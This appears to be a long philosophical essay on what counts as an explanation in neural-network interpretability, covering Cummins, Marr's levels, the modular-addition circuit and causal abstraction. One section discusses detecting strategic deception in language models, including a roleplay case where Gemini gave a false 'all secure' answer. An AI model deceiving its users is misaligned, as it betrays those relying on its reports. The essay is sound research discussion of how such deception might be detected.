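Suppose a program puts a thousand names in alphabetical order. We might explain that one part sorts the names from A to M, another sorts the rest, and the program joins the two lists. The parts have slightly easier jobs than the whole program, but they are still sorting names, and the organisation is trivial. Or we might explain that the program compares two neighbouring names, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and goes through the list repeatedly until no swaps are needed. Comparing and swapping are much simpler than sorting and different in kind, so the explanation depends mostly on how these steps are organised. As Cummins notes, the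 third measure, the complexity of the organisation, goes with the other two, because a wider gap between the capacities requires more organisation.

His own example of a poor analysis is an explanation of the noise the circulatory system makes. Each part makes its own sound, the sounds combine, and the noise has different tempos because the heart can beat at different rates. All of this is true, but it explains a noise by other noises, which combine with hardly any organisation.

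Cummins finds no sharp boundary between this case and a good analysis. He calls it "a case of more-or-less", so basicness in his sense comes in degrees, whereas Craver's definition makes something either a component in the mechanism for a given behaviour or not. If we want sub-capacities to be simpler, any cut-off for how much simpler, and so between a real explanation and a mere renaming, will be partly a matter of choice.

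The measures don't show whether an analysis is true. Cummins's later paper *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* compares two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in schools, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The claim that a machine multiplies by repeated addition scores the same on all three measures for both machines, though it is true only of the second. The machines give the same answers, but the second takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. Even timing could mislead, since someone might build a third machine that uses the school method and adds delays to imitate repeated addition.

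A simpler capacity also does not have to belong to a part of the system. Cummins observes that his ability to multiply 27 by 32 breaks down into abilities such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1, but as far as anyone knows these are abilities of the whole person. A language model that writes out a long multiplication line by line uses its whole network for every line, so it breaks the calculation into easier steps without going down a level in Craver's sense.

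However, Cummins thinks the analysis must eventually reach capacities that we can explain by the system's structure. Otherwise we have no reason to believe that it describes how this particular system does the task. His 1975 paper also illustrates a different kind of explanation, which doesn't break a capacity down any further. For example, an object rises in water because it is less dense than water, and a general law gives the upward force. In a neural network, an analysis could end at the weighted sums and simple functions that the network computes by design.

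### Sketches of mechanisms

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011) argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that explanations like Cummins's are incomplete mechanistic explanations. They call these explanations sketches of mechanisms, which omit some of the structural details. Filling in those details turns a sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. Piccinini's blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* concludes that psychological explanation isn't independent of neuroscience, because both describe the same mechanisms.

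If they are right, Cummins's ideal leads to the component reading. A flow chart of the steps in a calculation explains how someone calculates only because it partly describes mechanisms in that person's brain.

Other philosophers reply that a functional analysis can explain on its own. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) challenges the idea that psychological models fit smoothly into neuroscience, since the two use different basic concepts, account for different experimental results and face different tests. Figdor reports Daniel Weiskopf's argument that the components of some psychological models don't correspond straightforwardly to parts of the system. Suppose a flow chart has separate boxes for "recall the recipe" and "plan the next step", but the same brain cells do both. Then we can't complete the chart just by labelling each box with a brain region. Piccinini and Craver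 could answer that a component can be spread over many cells, but they would then need another way to say which cells' activity belongs to which box.

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that they argue from what functional analyses should be to what functional analyses are. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with them that leaving out structure does not create a separate kind of explanation. But she points out that functional analyses also describe the structure of a task. If that structure does not depend on the mechanism, functional analysis may be distinct after all. Long multiplication, for example, seems to have the same steps whether a child or a computer carries them out.

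Cummins gives some support to this last idea. He notes that the more the organisation explains, the less the physical details matter. He therefore finds it plausible that a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way, but not that a bell and a synthesiser make similar sounds in the same way.

The two sides disagree about whether a correct flow chart already explains the capacity or whether the explanation is still to come. Both can accept that a chart might be wrong about a particular system. The disagreement is hard to settle for brains because most of the details are unknown. A small neural network is a better test because researchers can inspect every weight.

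### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to each answer c from 0 to 112. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it became almost perfectly accurate on the rest.

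Nanda and colleagues found that a model trained on modular addition treats the numbers as points on a circle. As a smaller example, suppose we want to add 3 and 4 modulo 5. The answer is 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. We place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle at steps of w = 72°, a fifth of a full turn.

The embedding weights turn each token into a vector. They represent a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95).

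**Combining.** The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, the first gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is the point for 2.

**Scoring.** The output weights give each possible answer c the score

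cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The score is highest at c = 2, where a + b − c is 5 and the angle is one full turn.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer still scores 1, but the best wrong answers score about 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles at once, each with a different rate of rotation, where w is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113. Different wrong answers come close on different circles, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out.

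The evidence for this account is strong. Five cosine waves of the predicted form explain 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with these waves, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered it. They also identified the ten directions in the MLP's activations that the output weights use, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these directions made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

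### How the network multiplies

The account left out how the network carries out the combining step. The scoring step is easy to explain, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the weights can store them. But in the combining step, the network has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, such as cos(wa) and cos(wb). A neuron in the MLP cannot do this directly, because it computes a weighted sum and then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

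Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every possible input and showed that the MLP outputs the correct products. This establishes what the MLP computes but not how, because such neurons can multiply in more than one way. For example, xy equals (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4, so a network could approximate each square with short straight lines and subtract the second from the first.

Opinions differed on how well researchers understood the network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to other mathematical operations, described the algorithm as "completely understandable". *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) said that it was still hard to fully understand how transformers do modular addition, particularly in theory.

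*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the MLP works in a closely related network that adds modulo 59. The network's attention heads always give equal weight to the two numbers, so the MLP receives the average of their points on the circle. In the example with 3 and 4, this average is at 252°, halfway between 216° and 288°. The MLP has to double this angle to get 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the point for 2.

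Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one circle and has its own angle φ, called its phase. If the average point is at angle s, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s + φ)). The neuron adds this activation, multiplied by a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), to the score of each answer c. The researchers found in the trained weights that the output phase is twice the input phase.

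The doubling matters because of what happens when we add up the contributions of neurons with many different phases. If there were infinitely many, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

with φ running over a full circle. Since 2s equals w(a+b), the right-hand side is ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), the required score. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles. The function's value at a neuron's phase gives the height of one rectangle, and the size of the neuron's weights gives the width.

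Even eight neurons do fairly well. With phases 45° apart and s = 252°, only four of them are active, and the scores for 3 + 4 modulo 5 are:

| Answer c | Exact integral | Eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 | −0.54 | −0.48 |

The network's 512 neurons approximate the integrals with an error of 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the network on every input. The limit was 48% to 70%, depending on the circle, so the explanation does guarantee a limit on the error, but a much looser one than the brute-force check gives. They attribute the difference partly to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

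The integral also helped to explain why some scores were larger than expected. When two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, the average of their points is near the centre, so all the scores from that circle should be close to zero, but the real scores were not. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency, and that this second response favours the right answer in exactly the cases where the first one fails. Describing the MLP as a box that doubles angles could not have revealed this.

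The explanation does not cover every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and found that in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. In those 100, the approximation was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the circles. They did not analyse Nanda and colleagues' original network, in which attention varies with the input, so we cannot assume that it multiplies in the same way.

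### An explanation with a gap

Before anyone had studied the MLP's internals, the 2023 account already gave a good explanation of how the network turns 3 and 4 into 2, but it did not explain how the MLP multiplies. It divided the task into steps, identified which parts of the network carry out each step, and described what the MLP contributes without mentioning modular addition. A list of the MLP's outputs for every input is only a phenomenal model of the MLP. Yip and colleagues say that the brute-force approach provides no understanding of how the MLP works internally.

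The account also helped to explain grokking, in which the network's accuracy on new pairs stayed low for a long time during training and then rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage. They found that the circular method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy rose only afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. They could discover this without knowing how the MLP multiplies.

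For Piccinini and Craver, the 2023 account is a sketch, and the later work shows how researchers might complete it. Their opponents can point out that the sketch was already useful and that researchers answered a different question by completing it. The case favours an intermediate view, that the functional analysis did explain the network's behaviour but was convincing only because researchers had matched its steps to activations and weights as well as to the network's answers.

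### Scoring the explanations

By Cummins's measures, the explanation of modular addition improves as it becomes more detailed. If the network is described as adding the angles of the two numbers, its task is hardly simpler than the original or different in kind, because adding angles and ignoring full turns is itself a kind of modular addition. The trigonometric identities do better because they replace this addition with multiplying and adding coordinates, though multiplying decimals is not obviously easier than adding whole numbers. The integral replaces the multiplication with weighted sums and a function that sets negative numbers to zero, which a very simple machine could compute.

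| Explanation | Simpler sub-capacities? | Different in kind? | Role of organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds angles | Hardly | Hardly | Small |
| It uses trigonometric identities, with multiplication unexplained | Partly | Yes | Large |
| Its neurons approximate an integral | Yes | Yes | Very large |
| A lying feature causes lying | No | No | Almost none |

The explanation "a lying feature causes lying" does badly on all three measures. The only capacity it attributes to the feature is making the model lie, which is no simpler than the model's capacity to lie and no different in kind. It also describes almost no organisation, only that the feature becomes active and the model then lies.

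Treating the feature as a switch does not explain how the model lies, even though a switch is much simpler than what it turns on. To lie, a model has to distinguish what is true from what it is going to say, choose something false that the listener might believe, and put it into words. If the feature only switches this process on, the rest of the network has to do the lying, so the analysis still contains an unexplained component as sophisticated as a liar.

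Some of the explanations discussed earlier fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature responds to text that sounds like a villain. Recognising such text is a different kind of ability from giving malicious advice, but it is still sophisticated, and the account includes few of the steps between the two. Gong and colleagues explain tool calls better, because each component they cite does something simpler than deciding whether to call a tool, and the decision depends on how the components work together.

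An explanation of lying could improve in the same way. Researchers might find one component that carries the correct answer, another that tracks what the user believes, and a third that suppresses the correct answer when the two conflict. Each would do something simpler than lying, whether or not it was one of the network's real units of computation. Until researchers find such components, the lying feature is best treated like Fodor's little man, as a stand-in for steps that nobody has yet described.

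## Marr's levels and intentional descriptions

With modular addition, researchers knew what the network's MLP computes before they knew how. In 1982 the vision researcher David Marr drew a similar distinction for every device that processes information, and interpretability researchers often use his scheme. In it, a level need not explain the one above it, so the scheme is not a version of the basicness requirement, though the two are easy to confuse because Marr's scheme has a top level and a bottom level.

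### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which he describes at three levels.

At the computational level, we say what the cash register does and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect a bill to meet certain conditions. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper pays for them together or in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. According to Marr, these conditions together define addition.

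At the level of representation and algorithm, we say how the register adds, which depends on how it represents numbers. To add 27 and 35 in Arabic numerals, we add 7 and 5, write down 2 and carry 1. In Roman numerals, we can put the symbols of XXVII and XXXV together, exchange two Vs for an X and five Xs for an L, and get LXII. Both methods give 62, but they have no step in common.

The hardware level describes what carries out the algorithm. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) explains that a digit might be the position of a metal wheel with ten notches or the electrical state of a circuit. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a machine that uses either one.

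### Three descriptions of the same register

"The register adds" and "the register adds by carrying" both describe the whole register, so moving from the first to the second does not take us from a whole to its parts. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, therefore distinguish Marr's levels of analysis from levels of organisation, in which parts are lower than wholes. We go down a level of organisation when we turn to the wheel that holds the tens, but we can ask Marr's questions about the wheel too: what it does (counts tens and signals a carry), how it does this (one notch for each ten) and what it is made of.

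McClamrock proposes treating Marr's levels as questions that we can ask at every level of organisation. He thinks Marr combined two ways of changing a description, dividing a system into smaller parts and describing a part without its surroundings. In a carburettor, for example, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a hinged metal plate instead ignores its surroundings without dividing it into smaller parts.

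Craver gives an example in which the surroundings determine what a whole device computes. A machine subtracts 1 from 2 and gets 1. If the people using it treat these numbers as logarithms to base 10, it has divided 100 by 10 and got 10. The algorithm and the parts are the same in both cases.

Marr's scheme has something in common with the basicness requirement. A description of carrying explains how a cash register adds, whereas saying that it has the capacity to add does not. Bechtel and Shagrir report that many philosophers think the computational level only states the phenomenon and the other two levels explain it. If those philosophers are right, an explanation must always move down from the computational level, though not necessarily to the system's parts.

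Bechtel and Shagrir themselves think the computational level also explains, because it covers why a system computes one function and not another. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network in the brainstem receives signals about how fast the eyes are moving and integrates them, adding up velocity over time, to produce signals about where the eyes should point. If an eye points 5° to the right and moves right at 20° per second for half a second, it ends up at 15°. The network integrates because an eye's position depends on its velocity in this way, so another operation would send the eye to the wrong place. This explanation refers to the eye, which is outside the network, and not to the network's parts, but it doesn't cover how the neurons integrate.

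They also argue that a description of the hardware doesn't make the algorithm redundant. In their example from cell biology, two things, X and Y, inhibit each other. Under a wide range of conditions, this arrangement can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and turns off only when the signal is much weaker. The same explanation applies to cells in which different molecules play the roles of X and Y. We could not learn what these cells have in common from a list of the molecules in one of them.

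### Marr's levels in a trained network

Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels a neural network's arithmetic belongs to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place it at the level of implementation. They point out that, for any network, a record of all the arithmetic that led to an output is a "straightforward explanation" of that output. The record is even a formal proof that the input produces the output, but it is too long to be illuminating. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) places the same arithmetic at the level of the algorithm, but considers this a trivial use of Marr's scheme unless someone also interprets what the numbers represent.

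The arithmetic can reasonably be placed at either level. It is an algorithm relative to the chip, since many kinds of chip could carry it out, but an implementation relative to a method such as adding angles on a circle, since it carries out that method. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks make the two levels hard to separate.

The line between the upper two levels can also be unclear. Earlier accounts of how networks perform modular addition seemed to conflict, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that ignored levels of abstraction. It finds that networks with different circuits share what it calls a universal abstract algorithm. It assigns this algorithm to Marr's computational level, although Marr put algorithms one level down.

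### "This head is a name-mover"

A single claim about a network can belong to any of the three levels. If GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers call one of the attention heads involved, L9H9, a "name-mover". Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* distinguishes three things this might mean and asks for different evidence for each:

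| Level | Meaning of "L9H9 is a name-mover" | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Its function is to identify and copy indirect objects | Tests of behaviour on many kinds of prompt |
| Algorithmic | It carries out the copying step of a procedure | Swapping activations between prompts has the effect that the procedure predicts |
| Implementational | Its activations help to cause the right answer | Ablation, and a matching pattern in its weights |

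The swapping test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which compares a simple account of a network with what the network does. Suppose a second prompt is about Anna and Tom, and "Anna" is the right answer. If L9H9 carries the name to the output, then copying its activations from the second prompt into the first should make the model more likely to output "Anna". Ablating the head might show that the model depends on it, but not whether it carries a name, the name's position in the sentence or something else.

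Mechanistic Validity proposes tagging every claim with its level, so that nobody can present an ablation result as if it established an algorithm. The number of tags is not settled, since one of the project's pages uses three, another uses five, and its general taxonomy lists seven.

Researchers have good reason to want some such rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) checked a head in the language model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a head can be important to a behaviour, and contain information that researchers can decode, without having the role they assign to it.

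Claims about how a network works can also pass demanding tests. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that interventions certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tests are necessary because equally accurate networks can contain different circuits.

As well as being tagged with its level, a claim must make clear which thing it describes. Suppose earlier heads determine which name is the indirect object, and L9H9 copies whatever name they direct it to. Then "identifies the indirect object" describes the whole circuit, while L9H9 itself only copies a name. Both descriptions are computational even though they apply to different things, so we can't tell from a claim's Marr level whether it meets the component reading.

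### Looking for the deception circuit

The claim "the model is deceiving its user" is harder to place among Marr's levels than any claim about an attention head. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, call it an intentional description because it attributes beliefs and aims to the model. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system acts on its beliefs about what others think and how they will react. A camouflaged animal can mislead predators without such beliefs, and a model trained to always say that the sky is green doesn't need them either.

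Many researchers hope to detect strategic deception by looking inside models. Angelou and Smith argue that researchers find algorithmic facts about features and circuits there, and that nobody has worked out how these facts relate to intentional descriptions. The most convenient possibility is that one internal variable matches one intentional state. For instance, some models have a "refusal direction" that reliably makes them refuse requests, so we can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a reading along that direction.

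Angelou and Smith describe several ways in which deception might be less convenient:

- It might consist of simpler intentional states, each with its own internal variable.
- The model might represent the same thing in several overlapping ways, for example by using different algorithms for different wordings of a question.
- It might be a regularity in what the whole system does, with no variable that stands for it.

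They illustrate the last possibility with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. We can predict where a glider will go without following every cell, even though no cell moves and no single cell is the glider. A chess program that searches through possible continuations is similar. It treats one move as better than another, but this preference comes from the search as a whole, and we can't read it from any single fact in the algorithm.

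Angelou and Smith suggest that if deception is like this, looking for its counterpart in the algorithm might be a category mistake. They draw on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor to Oxford seeing the colleges, libraries and offices and then asking where the University is. The University is the way all of these are organised, not another building.

Ryle's example counts against looking for a single deception feature, but it is compatible with the component reading, which allows an organised set of parts to explain a behaviour. An explanation of the University would describe what its colleges and offices do and how they work together. A greater problem for the component reading is irreducible complexity, Angelou and Smith's term for when the only way to predict a system is to simulate it in detail. The system's parts would still produce the behaviour, but we could not describe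 their organisation briefly enough to understand it.

Angelou and Smith propose dividing strategic deception into capabilities that researchers can study separately: modelling the world, modelling oneself, modelling the user, pursuing long-term goals and hiding one's reasoning. This is a functional analysis of the kind Cummins recommends. It would explain deception by simpler capacities only if capabilities such as modelling the user could be explained without mentioning further beliefs.

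### The reply in the comments

A reader commented that Angelou and Smith had overstated their case. The reader argued that simple correspondences exist for at least some states, such as refusal, and that some research suggests models evaluate whether a statement is true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. The reader also disagreed that there was a category mistake, because some algorithm must produce the behaviour even if no short description exists. In the worst case, that algorithm is the entire network. The reader added that learning that the relevant half of the network is enough would be progress, and that this doesn't require a general theory first.

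Angelou and Smith agreed with much of this. They accepted that some states may have simple correspondences and that researchers can make progress without a complete theory. They opposed the assumption that every state of interest must have something like a refusal direction. They also maintained that a category mistake was possible, because if a state belongs to the model as a whole, it is wrong to think that some part or circuit implements it.

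The reader then offered a more specific argument, without fully endorsing it. If a model's belief in a fact corresponds to something simple inside it, researchers could catch every intentional lie by detecting when the model believes one thing and says the opposite. Strategic deception is a kind of intentional lying, so a model that never lied intentionally would not be strategically deceptive.

The reply objected that even if the belief that Paris is in France has a simple counterpart, the belief that "this safeguard is adequate" might not have one. It also objected that someone can deceive without lying, by telling people what they want to hear without caring whether it is true.

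On the first step, the reader cited research on finding and editing facts in language models. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the best-known case. Researchers found that activations in certain middle layers were especially important when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they altered a middle layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that they had changed something like a belief and not just one answer. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The evidence therefore supports a counterpart for the belief, but one that works only for some wordings.

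### Which answers are deceptive?

In November 2025, Smith returned to the problem with two colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). They point out that to test a detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and argue that such examples do not yet exist. Without them, researchers could not easily show that they had found a deception feature, even if a model had a simple one.

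It can be hard to tell strategy from habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to form a false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing whether it changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice has probably just learned a habit.

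Roleplay is a second difficulty. In a prompt from MASK, a set of tests for honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, which contradicted the facts in the prompt. It also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues showed it prompts of this kind and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Researchers who looked for a pattern common to such answers might find one that tracks fiction.

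Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a request to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity. The researchers think the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

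They then ask what internal structure a model would need for a detector to work, assuming researchers had good examples. In the easiest case, a deception feature is active whenever the model deceives. At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Some answers might look strategically deceptive, but those entries would share nothing in the table that a detector could pick up. No real model could work this way, because the table would need more storage than the universe has atoms.

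Smith and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, which are moves that open a line of attack for the piece behind. An opponent can use this habit to predict the program's moves. But the program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one may result from a separate search for the best move. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly this way, but the example shows that a description can predict behaviour well even when the instances of that behaviour have no shared internal cause.

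### Beliefs that are not parts

This leaves open what makes it true that a model believes something. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's definition, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Angelou and Smith mention his example of Martians invading the Earth. We would have every reason to attribute plans and beliefs to them, even if we knew almost nothing about what was inside them.

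On this view, an internal representation of a belief may be enough for having the belief, but it isn't necessary. Smith and colleagues contrast this with representational theories, on which a belief requires an internal structure that expresses it, such as a sentence in an inner language. The component reading fits representational theories better, since that structure could be a component of the system.

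An explanation that cites beliefs can still satisfy the independence reading. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who works out that Gemini is confused because it thinks the project manages its Python software with virtualenv, when the project uses Poetry. We can state this belief without mentioning Gemini's bad advice. We can also use it to predict other mistakes, and to predict that they will stop once the programmer corrects the prompt. "The model deceived me because it intended to deceive me" explains and predicts much less, unless we can add what the model wanted and what it thought the listener would do.

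Intentional descriptions are risky because we can adjust beliefs and goals to fit almost any behaviour. A model that gives a false answer may know the truth and want to mislead, or it may want to help and be mistaken. Smith and colleagues note that we can usually assume animals want things like food, safety or a mate, and then work out their beliefs from what they do. With language models, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. A model that only talks also gives us no actions to compare with its words. If the false answer is our only evidence of an intention to mislead, citing that intention explains no more than citing opium's dormitive virtue does.

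Chalmers would let researchers use more evidence than behaviour. He places Dennett in a tradition of philosophers who interpret people from their behaviour alone, and contrasts this with David Lewis's project of working out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. For AI, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts about a system, including its network's weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The aim is to find the system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. He calls this propositional interpretability.

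Chalmers argues that we need to know what a model is representing and its attitude towards it, as well as which concepts are active. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Attitude matters because a model that believes a certain group is often denied loans is very different from one whose goal is for that group to be denied loans. Chalmers would like a system, which he calls thought logging, that continuously records such attitudes. For a chess program, a log entry might give the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it.

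Current methods fall well short of this. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and Chalmers thinks that some latents don't even represent those. A "sycophancy" latent, for example, may be active when a model flatters people, but a flatterer need not be thinking about sycophancy, or even have the concept, so the latent may reflect a trait of the model rather than a thought.

Thought logging doesn't require each attitude to be a separate part of the network. Chalmers says that a network can have propositional attitudes even if its design is not built around them. He also considers the objection that we could predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, without mentioning beliefs. He accepts that this may be possible in principle, and that algorithmic explanations often predict better. But he argues that people might not be able to follow such an explanation, and that it would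 leave out the system's reasons and miss patterns that different cases share. He concludes that one behaviour can have several good explanations.

On many theories, a belief's content depends partly on things outside the system that holds it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. A person there could be just like someone on Earth but have beliefs about that liquid rather than about water. If this also applies to AI, no component of a network could be a belief about water by itself. Chalmers suggests that researchers could often use a narrower description, such as a belief about "the clear liquid around here", which depends only on the system's internal state. Even then, the belief might depend on the state of the whole network rather than on any one part.

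## When a high-level account answers to the network

An account of a network can leave out almost everything about its neurons and still make predictions about them. For example, the account "it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third" mentions no weights, but it implies that something inside the network represents the sum of the first two numbers, and that changing this would change the answer in a predictable way. The theory of causal abstraction states this idea as a precise condition, so that researchers can explain behaviour in high-level terms and still tie the explanation to the lower level.

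### Intervening and mapping

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the high-level account of it as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The network's variables are its activations, and its weights determine the rules. The account might have only a few variables, such as "the sum of the first two numbers".

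A map, τ, turns any complete state of the network into values for the account's variables. In the simplest case, researchers ignore some neurons, sort the rest into separate groups, one for each variable, and decide which value each pattern of activations in a group counts as. For example, if a group has two neurons, the activations (0.3, 1.1) and (0.4, 1.0) might both count as 3.

A second map, ω, translates interventions. It might translate "set these two neurons to (0.3, 1.1)" as "set the sum to 3". The account is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

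τ(network after i) = account after ω(i)

On the left, we intervene in the network, let it finish its computation and then map its state to the account. On the right, we map the intervention first, apply it in the account and work out the result. Both must give the same values. This condition covers changes made during the computation as well as changes to the input, whereas an account that predicts the network's outputs has to be right only about changes to the input.

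### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers usually test the condition with an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the state it had on a different input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think a certain group of neurons holds the sum of the first two.

1. We run the network on 1, 2, 3 and record the state of these neurons. According to our account, it stands for 1 + 2 = 3.
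2. We run the network on 4, 5, 6. Normally the neurons would now stand for 9, and the network would answer 15.
3. We replace their state with the recorded one and let the network finish.

The account predicts that the network will add 3 to the third number of the second run and answer 3 + 6 = 9.

If the network does answer 9, this is some evidence for the account, but the other two pairs of numbers lead to the same prediction. If the neurons held the sum of the last two numbers, for instance, the answer would be 4 + (2 + 3) = 9. A swap from a run on 1, 3, 9 separates these possibilities:

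| What the neurons hold | Answer after a swap from 1, 2, 3 | Answer after a swap from 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | 12 | 12 |
| First + second | 9 | 10 |
| First + third | 9 | 15 |
| Second + third | 9 | 16 |
| All three | 6 | 13 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the account give the same output.

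A swap can show whether later layers use the information in the neurons, which a probe does not show. A probe might be able to recover the third number from the neurons' activations, because they receive information about all three inputs. But if the answer after a swap never depends on the third number of the first run, later layers are not using that information.

A successful swap still doesn't show that the network has already done the addition. Neurons that held 1 and 2 separately would pass all the same tests as neurons that held 3, because swapping them would also bring a total of 3 into the second run. To find out whether the numbers are still separate, we have to swap one without the other.

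In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right on 88% of new examples, while an older type of network was right on 46%. Using swaps, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed a logical procedure that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. They found no such structure in the other network.

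### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, carried out the addition experiment on a real network. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. They then tested seven accounts of what each layer held, which could be one of the three numbers, the sum of a particular pair or the sum of all three.

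For each account, they used a method called distributed alignment search, which let them look for these values without assuming that particular neurons held them. The method rotates the space of activations and swaps only some of the rotated dimensions, in this case 256. Training adjusts the rotation so that swaps produce the answers the account predicts as often as possible.

Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be swapped separately, so GPT-2 had not yet added them. At layer 11, only the account in which all three had been summed still worked. The change was gradual, and no account involving the sum of a pair was fully accurate in the layers between. The account that summed the first two numbers did better than those that summed the other pairs, probably because GPT-2's attention at the second number covers the first number but not the third.

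Pîslar and colleagues point out that an account which predicts the results of 70% of swaps could be mostly right or completely misleading about what the network does. They suggest that the network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they combine accounts, using each for the inputs it fits.

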